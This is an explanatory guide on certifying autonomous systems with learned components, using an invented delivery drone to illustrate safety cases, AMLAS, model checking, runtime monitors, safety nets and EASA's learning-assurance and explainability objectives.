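The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the act and postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

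Even then, many autonomous machines will fall outside most of the act. In civil aviation, the EU only has to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the 2026 amendment also moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the act's direct reach and obliges the European Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The requirements to be carried over in both sectors include technical documentation, but the amendment does not extend Annex VII's access rights to either sector. The certifier of the example drone therefore cannot rely on Annex VII and should require the access it needs in its own conditions.

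Makers of medical devices and other products that remain directly under the act will face a combined assessment. The body that assesses the product will also have rights under Annex VII to data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model. The company prepares a single set of documents for both laws, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, though they can still ask for further evidence if the form doesn't contain enough information.

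### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Applicants have legitimate reasons to limit access. If the weights of the drone's network leaked, a competitor could copy the network, and an attacker could search for images that fool it, as the assessors do. The training images also show private gardens and the people in them.

Confidentiality duties partly address this. The AI Act requires notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). According to *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025), the act's oversight bodies may similarly obtain information but must keep it confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points to competition cases, in which courts can use confidentiality rings to restrict sensitive documents to a small group of named people.

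Casper and colleagues describe ways to let assessors study a model without giving them a copy. The company can run the assessors' analyses on its own servers and return only the results. It can also give them a mock model and mock data for developing tests, which it then runs on the real model and data. Neither method is perfectly secure, because some results would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. The survey therefore suggests a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

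Assessors can also inspect the evidence on the applicant's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and Annex VII requires companies to let notified bodies into the places where they design, develop and test their AI systems. On-site inspection suits the drone's training images because blurring faces to protect privacy before sending the images out would change them. Assessors could not then use them to reproduce the company's results.

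During an on-site inspection, the applicant controls the computers, so assessors should bring some test images of their own, choose which records to open, and keep a copy of the results. They should also refuse any agreement that would stop them from reporting a defect to the colleagues who decide on approval. Otherwise the facts might never reach the people who need them, as happened at the FAA.

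Casper and colleagues argue that such measures can make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Certifiers should therefore respond to confidentiality concerns by controlling how assessors see the evidence, rather than by approving a system without it. If an applicant still refuses to share the evidence, the assessors should treat any claim that depends on it as unsupported.

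### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or narrower claims, justify the claim.

For the example drone, one claim might be that it always has enough energy to reach the prepared pad. As evidence, the company reports 60 flights from the furthest delivery point to the pad, none of which used more than 18 per cent of the battery (both numbers are invented). The argument is that the drone diverts when the battery falls below 25 per cent, so about 7 per cent would remain on arrival. If the company made all 60 flights in calm air, the argument fails for a drone that may fly in wind of almost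 8 metres per second, even though the evidence is true.

According to Lee and colleagues, safety cases in traditional engineering rely on detailed specifications, known ways of failing and parts whose behaviour engineers understand. AI makes these harder to rely on because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Some models also change without notice because another company maintains them, and some tasks have no agreed right answers to test against. The drone's network avoids the last two problems because it no longer changes once approved, and people can label whether a garden is occupied. But nobody can trace its scores to a written requirement, so its safety case has to rely heavily on data and tests.

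Lee and colleagues also describe comparative arguments, where the claim is that a system is no worse than an existing one. Assessors should check whether anyone ever showed that the existing system was safe, since it may never have gone through certification.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method in 2021 for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They call it AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each of which produces records and a piece of the argument. For the drone's network they might work as follows, with invented requirements:

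1. Safety assurance scoping. The developers identify which of the drone's safety requirements the network has to meet, and where. Here the network must not score an occupied site as clear anywhere in the operational design domain.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this into requirements that they can measure. For example, the network must score at least 95 per cent of images that show a person below 0.95, even when wind tilts the camera by 10 degrees.
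3. Data management. They specify what the images must contain, collect them, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep separate sets for training, for their own tests and for final verification.
4. Model learning. They train candidate networks, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Model verification. They test the chosen network on images that played no part in its development.
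6. Model deployment. They install the network in the drone, test the two together, and decide how the drone should cope with the errors that remain.

Developers can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. An assessor can also use the stages to trace a problem to its source. For example, if the network misses sunbathers, the developers may have forgotten to require images of them in stage 3, or they may have required the images but failed to collect them.

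AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system. If that earlier work overlooked a hazard, the safety case will omit it even if the applicant completes all six stages correctly. The tests in stage 5 can check only the requirements that the developers set in stage 2. Assessors therefore need to examine how the applicant identified hazards before they rely on the six stages.

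### Arguing that a model is interpretable

An applicant may also claim that people can understand its model. Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) provides an argument pattern, a reusable outline that the applicant fills in to support this claim. The main claim in the pattern is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support it, the applicant has to show that the explanations use the right method and format, and are given at the right time, in the right setting and to the right audience.

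Suppose the drone's maker offers pictures that highlight the parts of a garden that most affected the score. Assessors would have weeks to study hundreds of these pictures with help from experts, but a remote operator deciding whether to stop a landing would have only a few seconds. The pictures might suit the assessors and be useless to the operator, so the maker would need a separate argument for each audience.

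The pattern helps assessors question a vague statement such as "our network is explainable", but the applicant still has to show that the highlighted areas determine the score. A safety case that rests on test results alone may not need this branch, but then the applicant should not use the pictures to fill gaps in the tests.

### Reading a safety case critically

A safety case states its conclusion first, followed by the supporting argument and evidence. An assessor who reads it in that order may find each step reasonable without asking what is missing. It is better to pick one claim that could lead to injury if it were false, trace it down to the raw evidence, and list everything that would defeat it.

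The evidence might be false, for example because people labelled the images carelessly. It might be true but fail to support the claim, as with the battery tests in calm air. A fact that appears nowhere in the safety case, such as an unreported crash, might contradict the claim. Assessors should list possible objections before they open the test records, so that good results do not discourage them from looking for any.

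Next, certifiers should identify evidence that nobody tried to collect, which they can do by comparing the operational design domain with the test conditions. The example drone is allowed to fly at any time of day, so if the company took all its test images around noon, nobody knows how well the network performs when shadows are long. Certifiers can also ask what supports each assumption, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review did with Boeing's assumed 4-second reaction time.

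Critics think the format itself encourages people to stop looking for problems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

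A well-known example of her concern is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws responsible. The people who prepared it missed the flaws, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

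Defenders of safety cases reply that bias affects every kind of assessment, and that others can at least challenge a written argument. The 737 MAX supports them to some extent, since its conventional certification also relied on an untested assumption. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and clearer and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

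Other researchers have tried to make looking for doubts part of the method. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that confidence in a claim should grow only as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, similarly has developers record and answer possible reasons for doubt, called defeaters. This meets Leveson's objection only if someone searches for defeaters seriously, because an applicant can fill a safety case with ones that are easy to answer. The certifier should therefore have its own assessors list possible defeaters before they read the applicant's list.

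### One branch for the example drone

The drone's maker claims that the drone "does not land on people". The assessors first ask for a version of this claim that they can test. The company responds that when a person is on the landing site, the drone begins to land less than once in 100,000 attempts. A separate branch of the safety argument covers people who walk onto the site during the descent. The numbers in this example are invented.

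The company divides the claim into two narrower ones. The first is that the drone begins to land only after five images in a row have scored at least 0.95. The assessors confirm this from the code and the simulator. The second claim is that the network gives such a score to at most 5 per cent of images that show a person. The company's evidence for this is a report on a test with 1,000 images of people, of which the network wrongly scored 50 as clear.

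To land on someone, the company argues, the network would have to miss them five times in a row. The chance of this is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 1 in 3.2 million, which is far better than the claim requires.

The assessors list what would defeat this argument. The company might have tested a different version of the network, or the labels might be wrong. The misses might also cluster, so that if the network misses a person once, it is likely to miss that person again. The digital fingerprint shows that the company tested the right version, and a sample of the labels contains no errors. The report gives only the total number of misses, so the assessors request the log, which lists the score for every image and identifies the person in it.

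According to the log, the 1,000 images show only 100 different people, with ten images of each. The network missed five people in all ten of their images, which accounts for all 50 misses, and all five were lying down.

If people in real gardens resemble those in the test, the chance that the network misses someone five times in a row is therefore

5 ÷ 100 = 0.05,

or 1 in 20. The company multiplied the error rates as if each image gave the network a fresh chance to notice the person, but five photographs of a motionless sunbather are almost the same photograph. Every figure in its report was correct, and the gap was in the argument that connected them to the claim.

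The assessors also see from the log that the company never tested the drone by flying it over a person, or a realistic dummy, lying still on a landing site. They ask for these flights, for a requirement based on the number of missed people instead of missed images, and for evidence from many more people who are lying down. Until the company supplies all this, they record the claim, and every higher claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

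## Checking decision rules that can be inspected

The assessors could confirm from the code and the simulator that the drone begins to land only after five high scores in a row. They could do this because the maker had written the landing rules by hand and used learning only to score images. Any applicant can make assessment easier by keeping high-level decisions in explicit rules or goals and confining learning to narrower tasks such as recognising objects.

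Developers often build the explicit part as a rational agent, a kind of program that *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes. It stores beliefs (statements about the situation, such as "the battery is low"), goals, and plans that link beliefs and goals to actions. These terms are metaphors, but an assessor can use the structure to see why the program chose an action. As *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) explains, the reason matters because a car that speeds after storing the wrong limit has a different fault from one that speeds deliberately to avoid a crash.

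### Three layers to check

Fisher and colleagues divide the behaviour of an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer makes fast, low-level adjustments, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows written rules in normal situations. The principles layer deals with situations where no rule applies or where obeying one would do harm. For example, an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash should enter a forbidden zone over empty land rather than come down in a town.

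| Layer | In the example drone | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | The flight controller keeps the drone steady in wind | Tests, simulation, and mathematical proofs that the control is stable |
| Rules | The drone lands, holds or diverts | Model checking, other formal proofs, automated searches for coding errors, and tests |
| Principles | Nothing yet: no rule says what to do if the prepared pad is occupied | Trial scenarios, or model checking if the program states its priorities explicitly |

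Methods for the principles layer are the least mature, and Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it. Some systems, such as robot vacuum cleaners, barely need this layer because they can simply switch off when something goes wrong, which a drone in the air cannot do.

Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what the rules should cover by starting with the licence a person would need for the same job. Assessors should then add what examiners take for granted. No regulation requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because any pilot would notice. A courier doesn't need to be told not to put a parcel down on a sleeping person, but a delivery drone's specification must include that rule.

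### How model checking works

Model checking is an automated way to find out whether a system can ever break a rule. It has four steps:

1. Someone writes the rule as a property in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually".
2. Someone describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. Some tools can use the program itself.
3. The tool starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, and checks the property in each new state. It continues until it has no unexplored states left.
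4. If the tool finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which lists the steps that led there. If it has explored every reachable state without finding one, it has proved the property.

Tests cover only a sample of what a system can do, so they cannot prove that bad behaviour never occurs. Model checking can, but the number of states it must check grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at each step, and more than a million over two steps. Fisher and colleagues call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out", because the proof is only as accurate as the property being checked and the description of the system. Checking the program itself avoids errors in the description but takes longer.

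### An unmanned aircraft and the rules of the air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked the decision-making program of a simulated aircraft. The program, a rational agent called the Executive, decided when to taxi, take off, change route or avoid another aircraft, and a separate control system did the flying. The team wrote 23 properties based on the UK's rules of the air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. The properties covered only some of the rules. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the rules run to about 15,000 words and some passages can be read in several ways, so formalising all of them would be impractical.

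An assessor needs to compare each property with the rule it represents. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to both turn right. The corresponding property is that if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. The property leaves out the right turn because the team assumed that the route planner would handle it. It also has no time limit, so a program that reacted too late would still satisfy it. Webster and colleagues state their assumptions, including that the sensors are always accurate, and suggest tools that can handle time limits as future work. In an earlier paper, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to a simpler model, which is one way to represent unreliable sensors.

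Another rule requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. To check it, the team had to add positions and speeds to the model. They checked a head-on encounter with one other aircraft, for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and found no violations. They then ran the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. One reason was that the model let the aircraft change direction instantly. When the team gave it a realistic turning rate, the distance in the model fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held at every sensor range tested.

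The original error of 309 feet did not affect the conclusion, but it could have. If the aircraft had passed 800 feet apart in the model, the true distance with the same error would have been 491 feet, which breaks the rule. Before relying on such a proof, assessors should check that the safety margin is much larger than the model's error.

Model checking also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. The Executive stored a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. The model checker found the fault in under six minutes, after exploring 28 states. Once the team had fixed it, the tool took almost two hours to prove the property because it had to explore all 365 states.

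This was a proof of concept on a virtual aircraft. Webster and colleagues say the model checker would itself need tool qualification before authorities could accept its results. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu later proposed a preliminary approach for a controller that selects a landing site, and wrote that no clear path existed for certifying a vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

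### Asking a robot why it can't do something

Explicit rules also let an assessor question the system directly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", which contains a rational agent that makes the decisions and an explainer that records what information the agent had and which plan it chose. Learning is limited to narrow functions such as classifying images.

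An operator could ask why the robot went to waypoint C instead of B, and learn that its sensors had reported an obstacle on the way to B. Before approval, a nuclear inspector could pick a point too close to a drum of waste and ask, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The explainer would make the agent evaluate an instruction to go there, without moving the robot, and report which rule prevented it. If no rule did, the inspector would have found a fault.

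These explanations draw on the same beliefs and plans that control the robot, which makes them more trustworthy than an explanation someone constructs afterwards. They can still be wrong about the world, for example if the robot's map puts the drum in the wrong place. A dry run also covers only one instruction in one situation. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore also recommend model checking, with the tool that Webster and colleagues used.

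The researchers had proposed this design but not yet built it. It follows from principles they had earlier written with staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's civil nuclear regulator. Under those principles, autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". The regulator's involvement suggests what it wants from applicants, but does not mean that it approved this design.

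### The example drone's rules

The maker of the example drone writes the drone's rules as a state table. After each image, the drone applies the first row that matches its current state and conditions. An image counts as clear if it scores at least 0.95. For this check, the assessors treat any lower score as a detected person.

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Battery below 25 per cent | Diverting |
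| Holding | Fifth clear image in a row | Descending |
| Holding | 30 seconds of holding have passed | Diverting |
| Holding | None of the above | Holding |
| Descending | Any | Descending, until the drone touches down |
| Diverting | Any | Diverting, until the drone reaches the pad |

The assessors want to check the property "if a person is detected, never land". They write it for the model checker as "always, if the latest image is not clear, the drone is not descending".

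Holding counts as five states, because the drone may have seen 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 clear images in a row. Descending and Diverting bring the total to seven. At each step the image is clear or not, the battery is low or not, and the 30 seconds have passed or not, which gives eight combinations. The tool therefore has at most

7 × 8 = 56

cases to examine.

The tool finds a violation in which the drone starts descending after five clear images and keeps descending when the sixth is not clear. The assessors had noticed the same gap when they asked about a dog running into the garden, but the tool found it without anyone having to think of that case. The maker adds a row above the existing one for Descending, so that if an image is not clear, the drone returns to Holding and starts counting from 0 again. When the assessors rerun the check, the property holds in every state.

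A drone that never landed would also satisfy this property. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example of an air traffic control system that prevents collisions by grounding every aircraft. The assessors therefore check that every flight eventually ends in a landing or a diversion. The repaired table fails this check because the 30-second clock restarts each time the drone returns to Holding. Washing flapping on a line could make the drone descend and climb repeatedly until its battery runs low. The maker fixes this by letting the clock keep running instead of restarting it.

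Now suppose that someone is sunbathing on the lawn, and the network scores the first five images 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. It goes on giving similar scores during the descent, so the drone lands on the sunbather. The proof is still correct, because the network never detected a person. The assessors proved

always (person detected → drone not descending),

but the safety case needs

always (person present → drone not descending).

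The second statement follows from the first only if the network detects every person present. The test log shows that it does not, and checking the rules cannot change that.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, and say that their guarantees cover the agent's decisions but not the effects of those decisions in the world. They therefore do not need an accurate model of the world, because the tool can try every combination of information that the agent might receive. For the drone, the proof shows that the landing rules are not a source of the danger, so the assessors still have to examine the network, the camera and the flight controller.

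### Runtime monitors

If the maker cannot show that the network detects everyone, the maker can add a runtime monitor to limit the consequences. A common design is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex component controls the system while a simpler, verified one monitors it. When the system approaches its safe limits, control switches to a verified fallback. According to *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), the fallback may perform less well than the complex component, but it has to meet the highest standards because it is the last safeguard. *GURU* (2026) traces the Simplex architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

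*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what developers should specify for each condition they monitor. If the drone had an infrared camera to look for body heat, the list might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- **Assumption:** nobody is underneath the drone.
- **Signal and update rate:** the infrared camera, five times a second.
- **Threshold:** a shape the size of a small child that is at least 3 degrees warmer than the ground.
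- **Response and deadline:** stop descending within 0.8 seconds of the image, climb and divert.
- **Responsible person:** a remote operator, who reviews the event before the drone returns.

Up to 0.2 seconds can pass before the next image, so the whole response may take one second. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone could descend another 1.5 metres in that time. If someone crawls underneath when the drone is less than 1.5 metres above them, it may hit them even though the monitor works as designed. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that detecting a violation is different from preventing it. Applicants have to show that the fallback can act in time and will be available when needed. Here, the drone must have enough battery to reach the pad, and the pad must be free.

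*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system gives it the relevant information. A monitor that read only the network's scores would miss the sunbather, just as the landing rules did. The network's estimate of its own uncertainty may not help much either. *GURU* notes that such estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data.

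An infrared camera is more independent, but its errors could still coincide with the network's. People sunbathe on hot days, when the lawn may be almost as warm as they are. The assessors should test the monitor in those conditions. They should also disconnect it to check that missing or outdated data counts as "unknown" and not as "nobody there".

An applicant should also measure a monitor's false alarms and timing in realistic conditions instead of relying on its settings. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. One monitor, set to produce 5 per cent false alarms, produced 26.5 per cent on average. Another produced only 2.3 per cent, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good. Each monitor raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover in over half of the runs where the researchers could compare the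 times. The chance to recover often ended early, so a late alarm was not always a failure of the monitor.

Monitors can work well on faults they were designed to catch. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot for grasping space debris whose monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on physical hardware also revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. But Fisher and colleagues warn that checking at runtime is unsuitable for failures that are unacceptable even if detected.

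### When a safety net can guarantee the output

For some learned components, developers can correct every known error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a design that combines a neural network with a lookup table of the inputs the network gets wrong. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if the input is not there.

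Their August 2026 study used two simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions. One version recommends turns and the other recommends climbs and descents. For both, existing tables give the correct advice for every point on a grid of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The researchers trained networks to reproduce these tables, tested them at every point, and stored the errors.

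| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points tested | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and lookup tables | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the errors stored, the combined system gives the correct advice at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for learned components. An applicant normally has to estimate how well a network performs on unseen data, but here no grid point is unseen.

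The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, which is a much larger system than the ones they tested. A plain table with one byte of advice per grid point would take only about 2.1 MiB for turns and 34.8 MiB for climbs and descents, which is less than their safety nets take. They estimate that better storage would reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, and they caution that none of their sizes predict how much memory the full ACAS X would need.

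The method works only if someone knows the correct output for every input, and if the inputs form a finite grid small enough to test completely. The system rounds any input between grid points to the nearest one, so the guarantee does not ensure that the advice is right for those inputs. The safety net would also reproduce any mistake in the original table.

The drone's network does not meet these conditions. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has

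256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸²

possible versions, and nobody has a list saying which of them show a person. The maker can add a monitor, but it will also need statistical evidence about the network.

### What explicit rules cost

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a compromise between explicit decision-making, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned decision-making, which typically works better as problems grow. Explicit rules can also be needlessly cautious. The example drone abandons a delivery with 24 per cent of its battery left, even when it is above an empty garden where it could land safely. A learned component could weigh the battery, wind and distance together and deliver the parcel.

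Writing and checking rules is expensive too. Fisher and colleagues say the biggest bottlenecks in model checking are describing the system in a logical language and specifying its requirements. They report that, because of the cost and complexity, the railway industry uses formal verification only for its most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking.

In other cases, explicit rules or guarantees reduce performance little or not at all. In the safety-net study, a worse network makes the lookup table larger but does not make the advice at the grid points less accurate. Explicit agents can also handle some complex decisions better than older designs that mix decisions with continuous control, according to research that Dennis and colleagues cite. The workshop report describes DAISY, a prototype for assessing patients in emergency departments, which applies rules written by clinicians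 so that they can examine its reasoning. However, the report does not compare DAISY with a learned alternative, so it does not show whether the rules made its suggestions worse.

An applicant who wants a learned component to make the high-level decisions should therefore measure how much worse explicit rules would perform. For example, the drone's maker could run both versions on the same 10,000 simulated deliveries. Suppose the rules deliver 9,600 parcels and the learned version delivers 9,680 (invented numbers), with no difference in safety. The certifier could reasonably decide that 80 more parcels don't justify losing a proof that covers every state of the rules. In heavy road traffic, where nobody can write a rule for every situation, the gap might be much larger, and the learned version might avoid accidents that the rules would not.

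## Judging components that learned from data

The proof of the example drone's landing rules does not show how reliably its network detects people. Assessors cannot determine this by comparing the network's weights with a requirement. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, calls the link between requirements and implementation in such systems "statistical rather than deterministic", as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recounts.

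A frozen model like the drone's still gives the same image the same score every time, so if it misses a sunbather in one photograph, it will always miss her in that photograph. The uncertainty comes from not knowing in advance which images the drone will encounter and which of those the network will get wrong.

### What can stand in for a line-by-line trace

Several kinds of evidence can together do part of the work of a trace:

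| Evidence | What assessors would look for in the example drone |
|---|---|
| A precise operational design domain | Limits on the sun's height, the camera's tilt and the kinds of ground, and a list of the ages and postures of people it must detect |
| Evidence about the data | Correct labels, and enough images for each of those conditions |
| Performance on unseen cases | The miss rate for people and gardens that the developers never used in training or tuning |
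| Robustness | Similar scores when the same scene is blurred, in glare or seen through a dirty lens |
| Stated uncertainty | An upper limit on the miss rate, and a warning when an image is unlike the training images |

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 3, reports that the agency calls the design domain a "proxy" for traceability. With a written rule, an assessor can say which rule produced an output. With a network, the assessor can say only that the output occurred in conditions the applicant had declared and tested. That is a weaker statement, and it means little if the domain is vague. The drone may fly "by day", which covers both noon and the last minutes before sunset.

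EASA uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for those of the learned component, which must be described in more detail. For example, the drone's operational domain includes a wind limit, but wind affects the network mainly by tilting the camera, so the network's operational design domain should state the tilt.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

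Learning assurance is EASA's approach to learned components. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) summarises it as everything the applicant does to show, with sufficient confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs as required.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W. In the first, the applicant specifies the component, prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. In the second, the applicant installs the model on the hardware that will run it and tests it again.

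The second V matters because installation can change the model. Suppose the drone's developers train the network on a large computer and then round its weights to fit it on the drone's small chip. An image that scored 0.949 before rounding might score 0.951 afterward, which counts as clear. Assessors should therefore reject test results that come only from the version on the large computer.

The process closely resembles AMLAS, but EASA's "verification of verification" objectives also require the applicant to check that its own tests of the data, the training and the installed model were adequate. For the drone, the applicant would need to check whether the test images could have revealed the problem with sunbathers, as well as whether the network passed.

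EASA states what applicants must achieve but not which tools or methods they must use, so assessors have to judge the applicant's method as well as its results. An industry standard, ED-324, should eventually help. Its developers were aiming for December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

### EASA's objectives for explanations

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, especially for neural networks. Issue 2 of its concept paper therefore adds nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, on explanations for experts. Separate objectives cover explanations for end users. The applicant must also carry out learning assurance, because EASA considers explanations impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

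Under EXP-01, the applicant lists the people who need explanations, their roles and the expertise it assumes they have. For the drone, assessors could accept an entry that describes accident investigators as understanding aircraft but not neural networks. They should reject an entry that lists only "technical stakeholders", because it does not help anyone choose a suitable explanation.

Under EXP-02, the applicant states what each group needs explanations for. The purposes should include strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting remaining bias, and checking for unintended behaviour. An acceptable purpose would be "to find out whether the score depends on the person or on the surrounding lawn". "To increase trust" would not be acceptable, because an explanation can do that without revealing anything about the network.

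EXP-03 covers explanation methods. Some describe the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one part of it. Others explain a single output. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most affected its score. Assessors should accept a method only if it serves a need stated under EXP-02 and the applicant has evidence, beyond a few convincing pictures it chose itself, that the method reflects what the network does.

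EXP-04 requires the system to indicate how confident it is in its output. A score of 0.97 from the drone means "97 per cent likely to be clear" only if about 97 per cent of images with that score are clear. If 120 of 1,000 such images show a person (invented numbers), only 88 per cent are clear, and the assessors should reject the score as a measure of confidence. The test should also include a realistic share of occupied gardens, because that share affects the result.

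EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. A sensor that detects excessive camera tilt checks the range. A distribution check could reveal that 60 per cent of a new customer area has gravel, which appeared in only 2 per cent of the training images. Assessors could accept the two checks together, but not a check that only confirms that each image has the right number of pixels.

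EXP-06 requires outputs to stay within the specified performance limits. The drone cannot measure its own miss rate in flight, because it cannot detect when it has missed someone. The company could compare the network's detections with those of an infrared camera and have people review a sample of images afterwards. Checking that every score lies between 0 and 1 would be useless, since wrong scores also fall in that range.

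For EXP-07, the system monitors whether its confidence stays at the specified level. The drone could hold its position when confidence falls below a limit. Assessors should accept the limit if tests show that errors become more common below it, and reject a round number that has no justification.

EXP-08 adds the results of these three kinds of monitoring to the data the system records. The drone should log the readings even when they are normal. If it logged only alarms, an investigator could not tell whether a monitor had found nothing wrong or had stopped working.

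EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later. Recording should start automatically and continue throughout operation. EASA distinguishes data for the operator's safety monitoring, for the applicant's continuing assessment and for accident investigations. For investigations, an airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash and keep its data without power. The assessors already require the scores and battery reading, and could accept a log that also includes the network's version and the images behind each landing decision. They should reject a log that contains only scores, because it would not show what the camera saw, and any log in a format that only the company can read.

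These objectives date from March 2024, before EASA's two later proposals. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency's account of the first, NPA 2025-07. The proposal addresses unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outputs and data from outside the operational domain. It would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, so it overlaps with much of the nine objectives. The second proposal would link these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

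According to mefby, Proposed Issue 3 keeps learning assurance, the W-shaped process and the distinction between explanations for engineers and for end users. It would also allow a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit to drop one assurance level, subject to firm limits and a decision by an EASA board. EASA's September conference paper does not mention this concession. A certifier that cites these objectives should state which issue it means, because the final text may differ.

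### Measuring coverage of the design domain

An applicant may have tested a system in low sun and with people lying down, but never with both together. To find such gaps, assessors can divide each condition into bands. Each combination of one band from every condition is a cell, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

Suppose the drone's maker uses 10 bands for the sun's height, 5 for camera tilt and 4 for posture. This gives

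10 × 5 × 4 = 200 cells.

Adding 8 kinds of ground raises the number of cells from 200 to 1,600. Adding 6 bands for how much of the person is hidden and 10 kinds of clothing raises it to 96,000. Each new condition multiplies the total, so 1,000 test images, which could have filled all 200 original cells, can now fill only about 1 per cent of the 96,000.

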